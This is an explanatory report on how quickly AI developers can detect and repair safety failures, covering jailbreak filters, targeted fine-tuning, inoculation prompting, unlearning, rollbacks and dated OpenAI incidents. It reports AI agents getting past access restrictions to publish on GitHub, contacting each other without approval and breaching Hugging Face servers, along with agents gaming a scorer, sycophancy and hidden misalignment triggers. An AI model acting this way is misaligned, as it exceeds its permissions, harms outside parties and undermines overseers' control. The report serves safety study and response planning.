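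Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, automate rule-writing. After each answer, a language model judges whether an attack succeeded. If it did, the system writes a general rule against that kind of attack, stores it, and can apply it to the next request. There is almost no delay before a new rule can be used, but each request requires several calls to a language model, and a badly written rule would take effect just as quickly. The system also writes no rules in response to attacks that its judge misses.

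### How filters decay, and how much repair they need

A filter that works when released gets worse as attackers invent new jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

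Weekly retraining prevented most of this decay. Each week the researchers retrained the detector on new requests that it had labelled itself, without human help. This reduced its misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels, because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognise most of the new ones.

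A detector retrained on its own labels can't learn to catch an attack it doesn't recognise at all. It labels the attack harmless, and retraining on that label could reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues add a slower monitor that tests whether a suspicious input also gets the model to answer other requests known to be harmful. The monitor found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed, but it raised too many false alarms for automatic retraining, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts. Their data are old, and they assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to evade it. The detector's performance could decline much faster against attackers who were trying to evade it.

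Sandoval and Topcu studied how often updating only a classifier's probes is enough to repair it. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harmful material entered a deployed classifier's traffic. After an alarm, the system obtained 300 labelled items and updated the probes, and it could repeat this up to three more times. In 79 episodes an update passed the acceptance test, usually on the first try. Under the study's rule, the other 21 required fine-tuning the classifier, though the researchers carried out only one fine-tune. When they allowed as many labels as the data could supply, 13 episodes still had no successful repair.

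The 79% figure overstates how effective the repairs were. An update could pass if it kept performance within 5 percentage points of the earlier standard, and only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harmful material than the probes they replaced. The one fine-tune was more effective, raising the share of unsafe material the classifier caught by about 6 percentage points. But in four of five runs it also caused too many safe items to be blocked until the researchers refitted the probes.

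In a separate test, Sandoval and Topcu increased the new material gradually. The monitor detected the change every time, but late, typically only when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be 11.5 million exchanges. This kind of monitor could detect a change in what the public asks for, but it would never detect one group planning an attack. To detect that, the developer has to review individual conversations.

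### When a quick repair comes too late

Peng and colleagues list three conditions under which rapid response can work. Somebody has to discover the jailbreak before malicious users do much with it, perhaps through monitoring or a reward for people who report flaws. The developer needs procedures and software for updating the filter quickly. And each failure has to be fairly harmless by itself. A filter that arrives the next day doesn't help if a single answer can cause severe harm, but the developer has many chances to interrupt an attacker who needs weeks of assistance.

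Sharma and colleagues used a simple probability model to show why long projects are easier to stop. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs one at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent in practice, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next. This is why the researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

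How hard a filter is to beat and how quickly the developer can repair it both affect how long an attacker has access. Suppose an attacker needs *F* days to find a working jailbreak, and the developer needs *R* days to notice it and install a filter that blocks it completely. The attacker then starts again. Over many rounds:

share of time with a working jailbreak = *R* / (*R* + *F*)

The fastest anyone found a high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Anthropic's system was 30 hours, and finding the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. At six hours of work a day, that is 5 days and about 17 days. The response time in the hospital incident was 7 days, and would have been 3 if the analyst had noticed the misuse after one day instead of five.

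| Share of time with a working jailbreak (illustrative) | 30 hours to find one | 100 hours to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Response in 7 days | 58% | 30% |
| Response in 3 days | 38% | 15% |

In this example, making the filter three times as hard to beat helps somewhat more than noticing four days sooner, and doing both cuts the attacker's access by about three quarters. The calculation understates attackers' access in that they can share what they find, but overstates it in that many would give up long before the second round.

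*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety case from estimates of how much effort it takes to evade a hypothetical developer's safeguards. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards, then puts the resulting estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would discourage or delay people who want to do harm. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so if evasion becomes easier, the calculated risk goes up and the developer can respond without waiting for a disaster.

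Such a safety case depends heavily on whom the developer hires to test the filters. A developer relying on the prize programme for the two-stage version of Anthropic's system would have concluded that universal jailbreaks were out of reach, but the outside experts showed that they were not. The safety case also needs a rule for what to do when the estimated risk becomes too high and no new filter is ready. The quickest option is to restrict the dangerous capability to vetted customers until a new filter is ready.

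## How quickly the model itself can be changed

Restricting access and retraining a filter both leave the fault in the model. A developer can also fix the model itself, but Google DeepMind rarely does this quickly. Rohin Shah, who heads its AGI safety and alignment team, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that most of the company's tools for responding to safety problems in deployed models don't change the weights.

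### One set of weights, a hundred requirements

DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini, its main family of models, and run it on a single serving stack. Shah estimated that the result has to meet about 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. When staff change the process to improve one of these, they affect others in ways nobody anticipated.

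Fine-tuning a model to change one behavior can affect others because the same weights process every request. If engineers fine-tune a model to disagree with users more often, training adjusts weights that the model also uses to write code and translate Thai. A filter has its own weights, so retraining it can't make the model worse at translation, although it may block a few more translations.

Suppose a fine-tune has a 1% chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, independently. The chance that it damages at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Testing for damage also takes time. If each of 100 tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, even a harmless change sets off about five false alarms, which someone has to investigate before release.

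Wiblin asked whether this fragility makes it hard to respond quickly to new safety concerns, and Shah said that it does to some extent. DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah's team has plenty of ideas. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need people who could get an obvious improvement into the product more than people who could work out the ideal one.

He also thinks that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions, because small changes in post-training can have large effects on it. Before every launch, DeepMind therefore tests for behaviour such as inciting violence. Even an urgent fix needs these tests if it changes the weights, because it produces a new version.

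Filters are easier to update, but Shah said they can't solve everything. He gave no examples, though some follow from how a filter works. It can stop an answer or let it through, but it can't supply a better one. If a model tends to agree with whatever users believe about their medication, blocking those answers leaves them without an answer. A filter also can't make an overcautious model answer a harmless question. And if a misaligned model writes code with a flaw that no monitor recognises, the filter lets the code through.

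### Repairs that leave the weights alone

The quickest fix is to edit the system prompt, which is text the developer places at the start of the model's input in every conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) groups prompting with filters as approaches that need no training. Staff can write a new instruction in minutes and load it onto every server the same day, with testing taking up most of the time before release.

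Adding an instruction to the system prompt to check users' beliefs before agreeing with them might make the model less sycophantic. But the model doesn't always follow its system prompt, and because the instruction applies to every conversation, it may also make the model argue with people who are right.

Small changes in a system prompt's wording can have strange effects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when a system prompt merely asked for answers in a template resembling code. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. The experiment is artificial, since the researchers included the insecure code on purpose. Still, a developer who rewrites a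 system prompt overnight can't know which old training data the new wording will resemble.

Activation steering acts on the model's internal numbers while it writes. Engineers record the activations when the model gives sycophantic answers and when it gives honest ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction, *v*. At each step of a new answer they subtract some multiple of that direction from the activations *h*:

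*h*′ = *h* − α · *v*

Suppose, for example, that *v* has length 1, and that activations measure 3 along it for a typical sycophantic answer and 1 for an honest one. Setting α to 2 moves the sycophantic answer to 1, as intended. But it also moves the honest answer to −1, a value the model may rarely reach on its own, so its behaviour there is hard to predict. Engineers could steer only when the measurement along *v* is high, but they would miss some sycophantic answers. Like a linear probe, *v* fits only one model's activations.

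Anthropic describes a use of steering that avoids some of this risk. AI agents working on sycophancy steered a model away from it to generate example answers, then trained the model on them. Steering gave cleaner examples than prompting did. Staff can check the examples before training, but the repair takes as long as fine-tuning.

### Targeted fine-tuning, by people and by agents

Fine-tuning a model to fix one fault requires a training method, examples and tests, which people normally supply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that did most of this work and reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger trial on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (earning a reward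 by exploiting flaws in how it is scored).

For each failure, four agents first survey the research literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. If the method passes, it is used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scores the result, and all five agents can see the score before their next attempt.

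The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes on each benchmark:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combine results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. Results of 90%, 90% and 0% score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. This stops an agent from scoring well by fitting only one test.

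According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

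For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's capabilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

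Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing results or being able to improve them. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest would be about 8 points too high. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

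The speed and price matter more here than who won. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips for training.

Side effects are harder to judge. The evaluator disqualified any method that left the model clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. Passing these three tests is little evidence that a method meets the other requirements on Shah's list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

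The researchers made the checks stricter in a trial on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The researchers rejected any solution that made any failure significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

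Sixty hours is well within the ten days allowed for building a fine-tune in the earlier hospital example, although a developer would still have to run release tests afterwards. The result covers only the ten failures the agent worked on. Nobody checked whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model at such an early stage would normally go through.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. The trial largely avoided this problem because it used failures that already had benchmarks. In an emergency the failure may well be new,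 and the developer then has to write good tests for it before any agent can start.

### Faults that survive the repair

Even with a good test, fine-tuning can remove a fault in the situations tested but leave it in others. Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, for example by lying or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair such models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

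In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when it was told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Somebody who knew about the recipes could guess this trigger, but a developer repairing a fault of unknown origin wouldn't know what to look for.

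Developers can also try to stop the fault from spreading while the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals.

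They think this works because the instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish answers likely. Training changes a model most on examples it was unlikely to produce, so training on Spanish answers with that instruction in the prompt does less to change how the model behaves in general.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three sets of experiments, using one sentence that told the model it was malicious. The models still learned the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. The sentence must also describe the problem, so a developer has to know roughly what is wrong with its data. A similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it had no effect.

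Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production. Dubiński and colleagues cite its November 2025 study of reward hacking, which applied inoculation prompts to reinforcement learning. Such a prompt can, for example, permit the model to exploit the scoring on coding tasks, so that doing so looks more like following instructions than cheating. In the same study, ordinary training on human preferences afterwards left a model misaligned in some contexts.

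Writing the sentence takes a minute, but it has to be present during training. If the faulty stage is already over, the developer must rewind the model and repeat that stage, as in Bowman's loop. Inoculation is therefore usually slower than adding a round of fine-tuning at the end.

Inoculation prompting also leaves the model with triggers for the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation sentence brought the misalignment back, and so did innocent sentences of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the method to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word as the cue. Every prompt containing the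 word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests another fix for these triggers: training the model to give its normal answers even when someone restores the inoculation sentence. Chen and colleagues caution that this kind of training can also reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

Some faults decrease only over several models. In its alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no single cause for a pattern of biased reasoning, but reported that the pattern had become less common from one production model to the next. Anthropic hypothesises that updated training environments caused the decline. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe, so it has since added tests for the specific behaviours.

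### Unlearning or never learning

Dangerous knowledge is a different kind of fault. It offers the clearest comparison between a quick measure, which is trying to remove the knowledge after training, and a slow one, which is filtering it out of the data before training starts.

Unlearning methods usually work on activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method, trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces activations close to a random direction, while other text produces the same activations as before. This is an ordinary fine-tune, but most of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation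 in which more than 88% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge came back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the slow alternative, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A keyword search first clears more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier then selects which of the rest to discard. A stricter version discarded every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

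The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about biological threats. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. They think the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good data, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

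The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and ran in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Most of the computing power goes to the pretraining run that has to follow. A developer can't apply the filter to a finished model because each document has already slightly changed a great many weights, and later documents have built on those changes. No separate part of the model holds the subject the filter is meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the same point, that models aren't organised in a way that suits removing a subject after training.

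Resistance to fine-tuning matters most when outsiders can obtain the weights, but it also matters to a developer that keeps them private. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the best post-training safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. A developer that relies on unlearning may therefore have to repeat and retest it after every model update.

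Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. The post-training safeguard was much better at preventing this, which is a good reason to use it together with filtering. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined dangerous text in the prompt with fine-tuning.

### Do slower measures hold better?

Filtering specific knowledge out of the training data is often harder to undo than unlearning it after training, but the size of the advantage varies a great deal. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, undoing RMU, an unlearning method, took a thirteenth of the fine-tuning data needed to undo token filtering and two thirds of that needed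 to undo document filtering. The difference for document filtering was much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues had found.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same stand-in and added a step to pretraining. After every 50 ordinary updates on filtered data, the model gets one update in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents the filter removed, which makes it worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each of the paper's largest models, with about a billion weights, needed to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles.

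| Treatment | Tokens needed to catch up | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied resistance by 20, while unlearning afterwards increased it by only half. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest models. But even the most resistant model needed only one ten-thousandth of its original training to catch up. None of these treatments seems durable against an attacker who has the weights and suitable data.

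The strongest challenge to the contrast is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026), which retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* in short runs of 293 updates, each repeated three times. As released, the filtered model relearned more slowly, reaching 58.5% accuracy on its training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. After an adjustment that took little compute and didn't change its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar adjustment slowed the unfiltered model, which then needed 225 updates to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the filtered model as released.

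Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. But their runs were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and on questions outside the training set the adjusted filtered model scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, though the margins of error overlap. The original result may therefore hold in longer attacks. The retest does undermine any estimate of resistance that comes from a single kind of attack. Slowing a model isn't a quick way to get lasting resistance either, since anyone with the weights could presumably reverse the adjustment just as easily.

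Waiting for a better pretraining run may not fix a model's harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which filtering toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that don't require specific knowledge. If that's right, a developer whose model flatters or deceives its users has to rely on post-training, which can leave hidden triggers.

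Slow measures also commit a developer to today's opinion of what is safe. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding more alignment research to pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with it. Researchers would now rather filter it out, partly so that models don't pick up the persona of a malicious AI from it, and partly so that a misaligned model knows less about the safeguards around it. A company that had committed to the first policy would have built it into every model it trained, whereas it could reverse a change to a system prompt in an afternoon.

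Glarou and Jaggi's experiments suggest that developers could shorten the wait by starting suppression partway through pretraining. Models resisted relearning better when suppression began 60% of the way through than when it began at the start, though they lost more of the related knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep. In a 100-day run, a developer could therefore decide on suppression as late as day 60. But the training data in these experiments excluded most medical text from the first day, so the results don't show how well late suppression would work on a model that had already spent 60 days learning the dangerous material.

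## What developers did when they had to act at short notice

A developer can also repair a model by restoring an earlier version. This changes the weights without training, and the earlier version has already been through the checks that make Shah's team slow to change Gemini. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of a model in public use. In 2026 it had to deal with more serious problems in agents it was testing or using internally. Its own accounts give enough dates to work out where most of the time went.

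### Putting back the old GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

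The whole response took about five days, including three to notice the problem. Once staff had decided to act, the new system prompt was in force within hours and the old model was back within two days, compared with the illustrative 13 days for a fine-tune. OpenAI didn't have to train anything, so nearly all of the lead time was for the rollout, which it did carefully to keep the service stable. It had many users to move. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

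The count is longer if it starts before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It now thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the kind of side effect that Shah described at DeepMind.

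A rollback doesn't help with a fault that every recent version shares, and it removes any improvements in the new version. Within those limits, it is close to an ideal anytime measure, because the developer has already built the older version before the emergency starts.

### An internal model, withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work on one problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't revealed.

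In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its outside access and published the results there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but withdrawing the model could not undo the publication, because other participants had already seen the post. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

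After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, though it doesn't say when. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reads everything the model has done in a session so far.

Monitoring a whole sequence of actions can catch violations that checking each action separately might miss. Suppose a company tells an agent not to share customer data. The agent copies a table of customers into a report, shortens the report into a note, and emails the note to a supplier. A filter that checks each action separately might allow all three because each is routine. A monitor that checks the whole sequence can detect that customer data has left the company. OpenAI's monitor can then pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

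OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because staff had designed the safeguards around these failures. One of the misses that OpenAI judged low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

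OpenAI restored limited access and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

### The Hugging Face breach

On the same day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses on the models it offers customers, to measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

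In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the events back to May 12, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for others in a shared internal service. Other agents found the message and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity at around that time, but OpenAI took no action that stopped it.

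On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents had overloaded the shared service until it failed. On July 5, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline that day and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6, with the known weaknesses fixed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

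Agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

Other activity by the agents inside the company set off OpenAI's own alarm on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day they asked Hugging Face to replace credentials they had found in the agents' files, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21.

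METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much to read that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

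### Where the time went

The table gives the dates for the three problems that OpenAI dated well enough to compare. Times are in UTC.

| | Sycophantic GPT-4o | Unapproved contact between agents | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | April 24, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | July 11, 2026 |
| Staff saw a sign | Before release; clear by April 27 | Late May | July 19, 12:03 |
| Decided to act | April 27 | July 5 | July 19 |
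| First measure | New system prompt, April 27 | Shared service taken offline, July 5 | Tests being stopped, July 19, 17:37 |
| Fuller measure | Old model restored, about April 29 | Service rebuilt, July 6 | Test blocked entirely, July 20 |

In the breach, noticing the problem took up about 97% of the response time. Just over eight days passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's data and OpenAI's alert, and another five and a half hours passed before the first attempts to stop the tests. With GPT-4o, noticing also took longer than acting, but the difference was smaller.

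The middle column is harder to fit to it. An internal team saw unapproved messages and internet access about two weeks after the first message, and OpenAI then took some 40 days to act. If noticing means that someone in the company sees a sign, OpenAI noticed fairly quickly and was slow to decide. If it means that the people who can stop the tests understand what they are seeing, OpenAI didn't notice until July 19 or 20.

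The second meaning seems more useful, because a sign that never reaches a decision-maker can't start a response. Using that meaning also changes what a developer should fix. Better sensors wouldn't have helped much on June 27, when the sensor worked, responders identified the test, and someone decided to let it run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report similarly.

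Two things limit how far these dates generalise. First, OpenAI wrote the accounts of its own response, and METR's investigators didn't examine that response or the planned repairs. Second, the published cases include only problems that someone eventually noticed, so they probably make noticing look quicker than it is. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

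Acting quickly still matters when agents work at machine speed. At 14:43 on July 19, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets belonging to OpenAI. Later that afternoon they gained administrator access to part of its research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That was too long, even though a lead time of a day and a half for a new filter seemed short in the invented hospital incident.

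### Pausing unless someone can show that the alarm is false

OpenAI's main procedural change reverses the decision of June 27. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system flags something worrying. For the most serious alerts, those staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working towards stopping severe cases automatically.

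If responders had followed this rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, before the agents read the secrets. It would probably have led to a pause on June 27 too, since the activity was real and nobody could have called the alert a false positive. But the first half-hour starts only when the monitoring system flags something. The rule doesn't limit how long the system can miss a problem, and the time before detection was the longest part of the breach.

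Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are false. Suppose that a breach would do 500 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.2%, a much lower threshold than most people would set by instinct. Now suppose that the company runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff get ten false alarms a day. If they can clear eight of them within half an hour, they still pause work unnecessarily twice a day, and they will come under pressure to raise the alarm's threshold. These numbers are invented, and a developer needs its own to judge such a rule.

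### Stopping is quick, starting again is slow

DeepMind's fallback for the fastest scenarios is to stop, and a developer can usually stop one training run immediately. OpenAI's experience suggests that stopping every use of a model takes longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

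Nine days passed between the decision and the last known copy. OpenAI has since started building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. A developer that counts on stopping as an anytime measure needs similar tools, and a list of where its models are running, before the emergency.

Getting back to work took much longer. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were also on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. On August 26, more than five weeks after the breach came to light, research was still resuming slowly.

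Pausing was quick, but the safeguards needed to resume safely took weeks. This is a weakness in the idea that a developer can wait for an alarm and then put a measure in place. It can, but work stays paused while the measure is built, at what OpenAI calls significant cost, and the temptation to restart early is strong. In July, OpenAI did restart early. It rebuilt the shared service in a day and resumed testing the day after, and agents found another way out almost immediately.

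The new rules shortened the next response. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company spent two and a half weeks working out stricter security requirements. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and by the next day it was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet those requirements.

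### Permissions, isolation and the safeguards that were switched off

The repair of July 5 and 6 mostly narrowed agents' permissions on a service they could still reach. Staff removed a shared credential, blocked the paths that agents had exploited, and restricted the requests they could make. Engineers can make such changes quickly because they know exactly what to close. But the changes address only known problems, so they may not last if an agent keeps looking for other paths.

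Isolation is meant to stop an agent from reaching anything outside, even if it finds a new path. OpenAI's agents had been working in sandboxes, which are virtual computers cut off from the rest of a network. But each sandbox could reach the shared service, and that service could reach the internet for its own purposes. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, with a second layer of network controls outside them, so that breaking one part doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. A crude version could be imposed quickly. On July 20 OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from the affected research systems, and it later removed the shared service from them completely. Restoring access for useful work was slower, because some research needs software packages or web pages from outside.

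Anthropic restricts access by offering one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Restricting customers' access does not protect against a breach like OpenAI's, where the users were the company's own testers.

The easiest measure for OpenAI was to use the system prompt and surrounding software it already had in its products. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that adding these could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

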